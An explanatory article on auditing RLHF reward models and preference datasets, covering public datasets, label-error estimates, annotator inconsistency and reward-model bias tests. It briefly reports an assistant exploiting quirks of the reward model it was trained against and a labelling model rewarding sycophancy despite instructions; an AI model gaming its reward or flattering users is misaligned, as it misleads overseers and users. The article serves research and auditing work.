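# Third-party auditing of reward models and preference datasets

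## Reward models, preference datasets and what an outside audit checks

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a network that continues text. Its developer turns it into an assistant through further training, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole scoring system is called the reward signal. Its best-known component is the reward model, a second trained model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Developers usually train a reward model on a preference dataset, a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label marking the one that a person or another model judged better. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

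The scores shape much of what the finished assistant does, and its users almost never see them. But several companies and universities have published reward models and preference datasets that outsiders can examine directly. An audit of this kind tests a statement about what the scores or labels reward.

### From one label to a trained model

The fullest public account of the process is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it built the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. A crowdworker typed a request, saw two answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and marked how strong the preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, so each remaining record has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but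 not whether the chosen answer was "somewhat better" or "far better".

To turn such records into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives answer A. Suppose A scores one point more than B. Then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of two gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Auditors therefore can't learn anything from a single score, such as 4.2, and work with differences between answers to the same prompt.

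Training sets the scores by penalising bad predictions. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives the penalty for each record as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31; if the rejected answer leads by one point, it is 1.31. Training lowers the average penalty by pushing the scores of chosen answers up relative to those of rejected ones. The formula does not include the annotator's reasons. Annotators who pick the same answer produce identical records, whether they picked it because it was correct or because it sounded confident.

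The formula also assumes that a single score per answer is enough to represent preferences. Real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that pattern. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that public votes comparing whole chatbots do not fit a single total ordering, even though GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection. It is less clear how much this matters for scores of individual answers. When Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual preferences, their reward model trained only on helpfulness data matched closely, while their model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

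The last step doesn't use the human labels directly. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning raises the average score. To test how far the rising score could be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against the first model and graded it with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the assistant higher than the second did, so part of the later gain came from quirks of the first model.

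In one test case, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other explained the Electoral College fluently but put the total at 270 electors and the winning threshold at 250 (the real figures are 538 and 270). The researchers had marked the first answer as better, but their reward models scored the second much higher. The researchers had written both answers themselves, and they suspect the models scored them wrongly because the text was unlike the training samples. The training labels may also have contributed, since Anthropic did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often chose answers containing dead links.

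### What the reward signal contains in 2026

The reward signal for HH-RLHF was essentially one reward model, but recent technical reports describe systems that combine several graders. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open Chinese model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, instruction-following and code, and a verifier model for science and mathematics. For open-ended prompts, a generative reward model (a language model that judges answers) scores each answer against a fixed reference answer, with a penalty for excessive length. Another model grades research reports against a rubric, or list of criteria. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar mix, chosen because rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, while generative reward models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

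The scoring component can change from one answer to the next. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for training AI agents, a router sends each output to rule checks, rubric scoring or both, and a model judge takes over when a rule check fails to run.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric's reward as the weighted sum of a judge's scores on each criterion. The weights matter as much as the criteria. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict what an AI agent will observe after it acts. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the average is multiplied by five, for a maximum of 25 points. For some of the data, a program also checks correctness and gives 0 or 25. The developers combine the judge's and program's scores at a ratio of nine to one. If those are weights on a single prediction, one that averages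 4 with the judge but fails the program's check gets 18 points, more than the 16 for one that averages 3 and passes.

Someone who audited only the checking program in that system would accurately report that it rewards strict correctness, but the report would be misleading about the training. An audit of a reward signal therefore has to state at the start which part it covers and how much that part contributes to the total reward.

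### The public artefacts

Most of what outsiders know comes from a few published datasets and models, and their makers obtained the labels in very different ways.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. When the company reviewed the workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so their pick is the rejected answer, and treating it as the preferred one would reverse the labels.

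*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from Tsinghua University and partners, has no human annotators. Four answers to each prompt came from a pool of 17 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored them from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes scored its own answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that it favours them.

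Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA used human annotators for the HelpSteer series. For the 2025 edition, three to five annotators judged each sample on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and wrote a short justification. The vendor Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding tasks, and the translation company Translated supplied those for other languages. NVIDIA banned the annotators from using language models. For each sample, it kept the three judgments that agreed most closely, and it discarded the sample if even those three differed widely.

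The LMSYS data come from volunteers. LMSYS began as a collaboration between several universities (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) and ran the website Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they asked for comparisons because so many different people were unlikely to share one grading standard. Later evidence supports that choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu tracked votes on pairs of models that never changed. They found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024.

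"The LMSYS data" can refer to any of three releases with different contents, so it matters which one is meant. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations but no preferences, while the large voting log that Chen and colleagues used has votes without the text. Shen and colleagues worked with a third release of about 55,000 comparisons, which includes both text and votes.

The Skywork series, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, is among the most prominent published reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked a small "gold" set, language models that saw examples from it produced "silver" labels, and a second, fully automatic stage filtered and relabelled the rest. Most of the training labels therefore depend on models' judgment, not on direct human review. Flaws can also spread through shared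 base models and training data. Of the 20 highest-ranked models on the standard benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

| Artefact | Maker | Contents | Source of the labels | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic | about 162,000 comparisons | crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Tsinghua University and partners | 63,967 prompts, four answers each | GPT-4 | Cui and colleagues |
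| HelpSteer3-Preference | NVIDIA | 40,476 samples | three to five screened annotators per sample | Wang and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena voting log, August 2024 | LMSYS | 1,799,991 votes, no text | website visitors | Chen and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork AI | eight reward models, training set of 26 million pairs | people, language models and earlier reward models | Liu and colleagues |

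### Accuracy benchmarks and audits

The usual way to grade a reward model is an accuracy benchmark. RewardBench, the best known, gives the model prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer and measures how often it scores the chosen one higher. By 2025 the leading models exceeded 95%. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores climbed from about 80 to over 90, results on seven newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. One reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the chosen answers to the mathematics questions put the result in a typeset box while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could pick the chosen answer by recognising the box.

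A reward model with a high benchmark score agrees with a particular set of labels, but the score doesn't show why. An audit instead starts from a specific claim. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2025) makes this distinction explicit. Its method takes pairs of answers that a reward model has scored, alters them in one defined way, such as adding typos or changing the format, and compares the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen answer before and after. If that probability falls from 90% to 60%, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.4, but benchmark accuracy doesn't change because the chosen answer still scores higher.

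Zang and colleagues report a weakness only if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than a margin set by the auditor. They also correct for the number of alterations tried, because each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. The margin has no natural value, so two auditors with the same data can reach opposite verdicts by choosing different margins. This is a good reason to fix the margin before looking at the results.

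### First, second and third parties

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Auditors in other industries classify audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the developer examines itself, as Anthropic did when it tested its reward models for gender bias. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a stake in the developer's product, such as a firm that inspects a reward model before licensing it. A third-party auditor is independent of the developer and answers to someone besides the developer.

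Outside evaluators vary in how independent they are. Zang and colleagues disclose that some of the models they evaluated came from institutions with which they have or once had ties. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information. By that standard, most studies of published reward models are third-party evaluations rather than audits. Using "audit" more broadly is reasonable for artefacts that anyone can download, because outsiders already have what they need to examine. When reward signals are private, getting access is the main difficulty.

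### The stages of an audit

An audit of a reward model or preference dataset runs through five stages. The election question can serve as the example.

1. Claim. The auditor writes down a statement that evidence could refute: "On factual questions, this reward model scores an honest admission of ignorance above a fluent false answer." The statement needs a range of prompts and a margin for failure. It may come from the developer's own publications or from an outside standard.

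2. Artefact. The auditor identifies exactly what is under examination, down to the component of the reward signal, the version of the model or the release of the data. For a private system, the auditor also needs evidence that this is the component the developer used in training, and the access required depends on the claim.

3. Test. For a dataset, the auditor inspects or relabels a sample. For a reward model, the auditor builds matched pairs, two answers that differ as nearly as possible in one feature only, and compares their scores. The election pair is a poor test by itself, since its answers differ in accuracy, length and tone all at once. A better design adds a fluent true answer of the same length as the false one. If those two score alike, the reward model is failing to register accuracy, and a preference for long answers cannot explain the result.

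4. Effect on the trained model. A skewed score does harm through training, and other components of the reward signal may cancel it or make it worse. The auditor therefore examines a model trained with that signal, here to see whether it admits ignorance less often than it did before.

5. Report. Brundage and colleagues would include the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with their reasoning, recommendations, and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. Those conditions can lapse quickly. In the final phase of the HH-RLHF work, Anthropic updated its reward models roughly every week, so a finding about any one of them would have needed a version number and a date.

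## How to audit the labels in a preference dataset

A reward model learns what to reward from its labels, so an auditor with access to the preference dataset should examine it before testing the model. The auditor should first find out where the records came from and what instructions the annotators had, then look for duplicates and overlap with test sets, estimate how many labels are wrong, check whether annotators label the same comparison the same way twice, and finally work out what the labels reward. The order matters because the early steps affect how to interpret the later results. An error rate, for example, is hard to interpret until the auditor knows what question the annotators were answering.

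### Provenance and labelling instructions

The auditor starts by establishing who produced the labels, what they were asked to judge, and how the developer filtered the results. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset shows how much the instructions matter. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, which they believe was the first external audit of a preference dataset. About 73% of HH-RLHF concerns helpfulness and the rest harmlessness. For the harmlessness portion, Anthropic told crowdworkers to compare answers only on harm but didn't define harm. They interpreted the task very differently. Some asked about bestiality or violent crime, while one asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. All these comparisons carry the same weight in the dataset.

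Chehbouni and colleagues then drew up three categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random 4,200 of the 42,000 answers that had won these comparisons. Only 11.8% were acceptable: the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse. Sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers classified the answers themselves, which is a larger source of uncertainty.

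Anthropic asked for a comparison, and a harmful answer can still be the less harmful of two, so the 43.7% is not a rate of label error. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between the answers, so for that purpose the label is correct. But developers often train an assistant to imitate the chosen answers alone before they use the comparisons, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their own experiments. That step treats a less harmful answer as a good one. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer used the data as well as what it contains.

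The many failed answers are a problem for either use. Workers reasonably preferred a failed answer to a toxic one, but a model trained on thousands of such choices could learn that a failed answer is a safe response.

Counting terms in the prompts can also reveal problems. Chehbouni and colleagues searched for 50 identity terms and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness portion, while "American" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness portion. A model could learn from this imbalance to associate some groups with requests it should refuse, even if every label is right.

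### Duplicates and overlap with test sets

Auditors can easily find exact duplicates by comparing the text of the records. To find near-duplicates, they usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They must then judge where to set the cut-off for a match. A low cut-off catches more paraphrases but also matches questions that need different answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a cut-off of 0.9 to match similar prompts in one dataset and 0.7 in another.

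The auditor should delete duplicate records only if they were copied by accident, because each such copy counts one judgment twice. If two people labelled the same comparison independently, or one person labelled it twice, those records are the best evidence available of how reliable the labels are. Repeats with opposite labels are especially useful, because no reward model can get both of them right.

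Overlap with a test set is more serious, since a reward model can score well from memory. The risk grows when developers pool many sources, as Skywork AI did, because the same prompt can come from several of them. The auditor should compare the prompts and the answers with each benchmark, because a shared prompt with new answers reveals less of the test than a shared answer pair with its label. It is then worth reporting the reward model's accuracy with and without the overlapping items to show how much the overlap could affect the score.

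At this point, it is also worth measuring how similar the two answers in each pair are. Shen and colleagues found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of closely similar answers than UltraFeedback. Both answers in an HH-RLHF pair came from models of the same family. People agree less often when two answers are close in quality, so an auditor should expect noisier labels there.

### From agreement to an error rate

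The usual way to estimate label error begins with how often two annotators agree. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Shen and colleagues cite a 73% agreement rate from earlier work on general instructions. Solving for p gives (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.84, so roughly 16% of the labels would be wrong. The same calculation gives 14% for summaries, where they cite 76% agreement.

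The formula also shows why a common shortcut overstates label error. If an auditor hires one new, equally accurate annotator to relabel a sample and counts the mismatches, the mismatch rate would be 27%, well above the true error rate of 16%, because the new annotator makes mistakes too. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right about 93% of the time, so it is a better standard to check the labels against.

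An error rate estimated from annotator agreement can be too low when annotators tend to be fooled by the same things. For example, if two annotators both prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong number of presidential electors, they agree, but both labels are wrong.

A deeper problem is the assumption that a right answer exists. Preferences are most useful where there is none. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Suppose that 84% of people prefer one poem, 16% prefer the other, and nobody labels carelessly. Two people picked at random will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is 73% again, even though none of the labels is wrong.

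Two annotators would agree 73% of the time if each mislabeled 16% of comparisons, or if 16% of annotators had the opposite preference. Asking the same people to label the same comparisons again would distinguish the two cases. Their second answers would match their first only 73% of the time if the disagreement came from independent mistakes, but always if it came from settled tastes.

A reward model can stay accurate when many of its training labels are wrong, so its accuracy doesn't show that the labels are correct. Shen and colleagues took four preference datasets and swapped the chosen and rejected answers at random in 30% of the training records. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. If the true chance that people prefer answer A is P, flipping a random share q of the labels changes it to (1 − 2q)P + q. With q at 0.3, a 90% preference becomes 66%, and the gap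 between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7, but A still scores higher. Random errors therefore narrow the gaps between scores but rarely reverse which answer scores higher. Errors in a consistent direction are more dangerous because they can push a preference past 50% and reverse the ranking.

One result from this experiment shows why the overlap check should come first. On HH-RLHF, a reward model built on Llama2-7B kept 79% of its accuracy after the flips, while one built on the chat version kept 93%. Meta had already trained the chat version on part of HH-RLHF, which probably explains some of its resilience, though it also held up better on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. An auditor who used the chat version to judge HH-RLHF's labels would be relying on a model already trained on some of them.

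### Why published error estimates differ

Researchers have tried to estimate label error without hiring anyone, by training a model on the labels and counting how often it contradicts them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a record when a classifier's predictions suggest its label is wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model instead. The results vary enormously:

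| Dataset | Estimate | What the researchers counted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 47.8% | samples that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | samples that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 25% | comparisons on which a reward model disagreed with the label | Xu and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | samples that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |
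| HelpSteer | 3.6% | samples that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |

Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a sample. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, almost exactly twice the 161,000 comparisons in its training set. They appear to have counted each answer as a separate sample, labeled good if annotators chose it and bad if annotators rejected it. That would fit their method, which scores one answer at a time.

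Treating every chosen answer as good and every rejected answer as bad can make correct labels look like errors. If a prompt has a good, a middling and a poor answer, the middling one is correctly chosen over the poor one and correctly rejected in favor of the good one. The same text then counts as good in one record and bad in the other, and a classifier that sees only that text must contradict one of the labels. HH-RLHF is especially prone to this problem because its chosen and rejected answers are often so similar. SHP, a Stanford dataset built from pairs of Reddit replies, also records which of two answers people preferred, so a good reply can be labeled "rejected".

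HelpSteer and UltraFeedback started with a different kind of label, a rating of a single answer. HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback answer an overall score from 1 to 10. For their experiments, Pan and colleagues split these scores into high and low at the median. Because each rating describes only one answer, a classifier has a fair chance of predicting it from that answer, which partly explains the low flag rates.

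Classifiers that flag suspect labels can't prove that the ratings are correct. They find labels that depart from the dataset's own pattern, so they miss errors that run through the whole dataset. If GPT-4 consistently overrates confident answers, a classifier trained on its ratings will learn the same bias and flag very few of them.

The estimate by Xu and colleagues avoids the problem of the middling answer because it uses a reward model to compare two answers to the same prompt. They trained the model on all the original human labels, scored the same comparisons, and flipped every label where the rejected answer scored higher. This flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. The model may have memorised some of the wrong labels during training, which would lower these percentages, while its own misjudgments would raise them. If the model made mistakes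 as often as the annotators, and independently of them, 25% disagreement would correspond to about 15% wrong labels. Independence is doubtful, because the model learned from those annotators.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the flips helped. They trained a small language model on each version of the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of the model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, the win rate rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with the flipped ones. On TL;DR, it rose from 59.4% to 60.2%. With about 4,000 test prompts, the gain on HH-RLHF is well beyond chance, but the one on TL;DR is not. Even the HH-RLHF gain shows only that training on the flipped labels produced answers that Claude preferred more often. If the reward model and Claude were both biased toward the same style, the flips would spread that bias through the dataset and still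 raise the win rate.

The researchers then used the flipped labels as the correct answers in all their other experiments, so their accuracy figures for HH-RLHF are based on different labels from other people's figures.

The flags are more useful for choosing which records to read first than for estimating a dataset's error rate, so none of these percentages should be quoted as that rate. To estimate it, an auditor should draw a random sample of all records, flagged or not, and have a panel judge the sample against written criteria.

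### Checking annotators against themselves

Companies often monitor annotators by comparing their labels with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly for preferences. In the paper's model, an annotator judges a comparison carefully with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. If a comparison divides the public evenly, a careful annotator will match the expert half the time, and so will someone who flips coins on everything, so the company can't use the check to tell them apart.

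Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether annotators give the same answer when they see the same comparison twice. Suppose an annotator pays attention with probability c each time, always gives the same answer when paying attention, and otherwise picks at random. The two answers then match with probability c² + (1 − c²)/2, which is 82% for an annotator who pays attention 80% of the time and 58% for one who does so 40% of the time. This difference appears even where tastes are evenly divided. The repeats need to be far enough apart that annotators don't just remember their earlier answers.

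Few published datasets allow this check. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used ones rarely contain two ratings of the same item by the same person. HH-RLHF also doesn't identify its annotators. A small group of workers produced most of its data, so one person's habits could have shaped thousands of labels, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets that allow comparisons between one person's ratings. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Both use a scale of roughly 100 points. The researchers paired similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

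The median PRISM annotator was also reportedly inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is compatible with the overall rate of 20% only if the less consistent half of the annotators supplied at most about a third of the pairs. The overall rate is safer to quote.

One person rated the assistant's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases like this, in which ratings of an identical prompt and answer differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers from people who have no real opinion. In another 14, people seemed to form a view on the spot. One annotator gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. The remaining five involved confusion about the task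 or a genuine opinion that hadn't settled. The researchers inferred these causes from the content, so the split is only a rough guide.

Wording also affected the ratings. PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. In 17% of the observations on these pairs, one person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

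Ghafouri and colleagues found that these inconsistencies don't cancel out across many annotators the way random errors mostly would. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13-point gap between the two halves as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

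The scale itself may explain part of the connection. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep harsh raters. An auditor could test this by comparing annotators with similar average ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. The 18.6% shows that harm verdicts depend heavily on which annotators stay in the pool. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't mean the filtered verdicts are right.

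Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain the inconsistencies, since they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. The annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistencies, so a company couldn't have screened out the inconsistent annotators in advance.

Annotators' preferences may also change over a working day or a long project. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or distress could shift what people prefer, for instance after long exposure to disturbing material. The paper sets out five testable predictions, an audit protocol and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no test results.

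The statistical part of the argument holds whether or not the effect is real. Suppose that a rested annotator picks the emotionally warmer of two answers 50% of the time and a strained one 70% of the time, and that strained annotators supply 40% of the labels. The warmer answer then wins 58% of comparisons, and a reward model would learn to score it about 0.3 points higher. Collecting more labels would average out random variation but not this persistent shift, which would only become easier to learn.

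No one knows whether annotators shift in this way. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderators, and much less concerns people who compare chatbot answers. Public datasets also seldom record workload, breaks or what an annotator saw earlier in the day. A proper test will probably require records from the companies that manage the work.

### When disagreement is information

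Many researchers object to treating disagreement as error, because people differ in their values and a dataset that labels the minority view as noise will train a model to ignore it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where people hold settled preferences, but they argue that efforts to represent diverse preferences usually assume that every label reflects a settled preference.

Repeated ratings let an auditor distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within one annotator. If two annotators give opposite answers and both repeat them a month later, that is good evidence that their preferences differ. If both change their answers, there may be no stable preference to represent. An annotator who picks the same answer in 75% of repeats has a weak preference, which can still be reasonable to train on.

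Some stable disagreements come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Giving annotators the same item twice won't reveal this, because each may answer consistently. The auditor has to interview annotators or look for groups whose answers diverge on particular kinds of item, and the remedy is clearer instructions.

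A preference dataset should keep individual labels, not just the majority verdict. If 84% of individual labels favour an answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model can learn the split as a gap of about 1.7 points. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, an 84% preference looks the same as a unanimous one. Discarding the most contested comparisons, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, probably removes many careless labels, but it also removes real disagreement and makes the remaining dataset look more reliable than people's judgments are. An auditor should ask for the individual labels and the discarded records, and report agreement with and without the discarded records.

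### What the labels reward

A preference dataset can reward something its makers didn't intend, even if its annotators are consistent and make few mistakes. To find out what it rewards, an auditor has to compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones, not just describe the dataset's contents.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories from the philosophical literature to identify the human values in HH-RLHF. Five researchers used the categories to code 6,501 preferences. On 200 items that all five coded independently, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the preferences and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, while justice and human or animal rights made up only 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these codes and applied it to the whole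 dataset. In a check of 500 classifications from the datasets they studied, 84% were correct.

They conclude that HH-RLHF under-represents social and civic values, but the shares are nearly the same in the chosen and rejected texts. The classifier assigned wisdom or knowledge to 33.8% of the chosen texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights to 1.76% of each. Since a reward model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected texts, these figures give almost no sign that the labels favour one value over another. They mostly reflect what people asked about. For example, someone who asks where to get a flu jab is seeking information, whichever answer is preferred.

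The method may also have hidden real differences between the chosen and rejected texts. The classifier read at most 128 tokens, or fragments of words, from each text. In a longer conversation, the two versions are identical up to the final answer, so if the classifier read from the beginning, it could have seen the same words in both. The study is good evidence of which topics HH-RLHF covers, and its finding that justice is rare suggests that a reward model had few examples of it to learn from. But the study can't show how the labels treat justice when the subject comes up.

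*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for examining the preferences directly. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a text's embedding as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, in the hope that each feature will match a recognisable idea. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, describes embedding the answers, extracting the features, and selecting those that predict which answer annotators preferred. One such feature was the use of several paragraphs and headings. In the six datasets studied in that version, five to ten features accounted for much of the measured preference signal.

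The method separates two questions that the value study combined: which preferences a dataset can measure, and which preferences the annotators expressed. Annotators can't express a preference about humour, for example, if the two answers are always equally serious. Movva and colleagues applied the method to votes from Chatbot Arena and found that users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. They relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance.

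That result is a strong reason to inspect the labels before training on them, but a feature that predicts the votes may not be the reason for them. For example, refusals may lose because they are shorter, since annotators often choose longer answers. Separating the two effects requires pairs of responses that are matched on length, where only one is a refusal. Repeating the analysis for different groups of annotators, where the data allow it, is also useful because an overall preference can hide groups with opposite preferences.

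### Labels given by models

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to audit the labels a language model produces rather than its written instructions, even though the instructions are often public or easy to obtain. The researchers took the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave that explicitly discourages sycophancy, and turned it into a rubric of 329 items. They used 89 of these items in their experiments. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each wrote answers, scored them on the rubric, and separately ranked them under the constitution's guidance.

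The researchers then looked for the weights on the rubric items that best reproduced each model's rankings. If a model's rankings followed the constitution, sycophancy should have had a negative weight. The weight was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen, and positive for Gemma. A reward model trained on Gemma's labels would learn to reward sycophancy, even though Gemma had been instructed to discourage it.

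This happened with one of three models, so it isn't evidence that such labels usually fail. A weight fitted alongside 88 others can also pick up the effect of something related, such as warmth or agreement that the user deserved. Gaebler and colleagues reduced this risk by removing the user's stated opinion from the prompt and having the grader score sycophancy by whether the substance of the model's answer changed.

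An auditor can test whether a labelling model rewards agreement with the user by giving it a poem and two reviews, one favourable and one critical. The model chooses between the reviews once when the user claims to love the poem, once when the user claims to hate it, and once when the user gives no opinion. The poem and reviews stay the same, so if the label follows the user's opinion across many such cases, the model is rewarding agreement.

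## Testing a reward model for length, style and other known biases

A reward model can pick up a bias even from carefully checked labels, so an auditor also needs to test the model's scores. The common known biases involve length, formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, and an answer's position in a list. Anyone can run these tests on a published model, but choosing a method is harder because two reasonable methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

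*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both a bias towards long answers and a bias against them in one of Skywork AI's reward models. On a broad benchmark, the model tends to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between score and length (1 would mean that they always rise together, 0 that they are unrelated). But when the researchers padded correct answers to maths problems, the model picked them over wrong answers 68% of the time, down from 75% for the unpadded versions.

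### Correlating the score with a feature

The simplest method is to score many answers with the reward model and check whether the score rises with the feature being tested. Work on length bias began this way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the wordiness of chatbots trained with RLHF to their reward models. Researchers had noticed this wordiness for years but had mostly blamed the training algorithm. The team trained one reward model on each of three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of answers to general questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with dialogues and automatically generated labels. The correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

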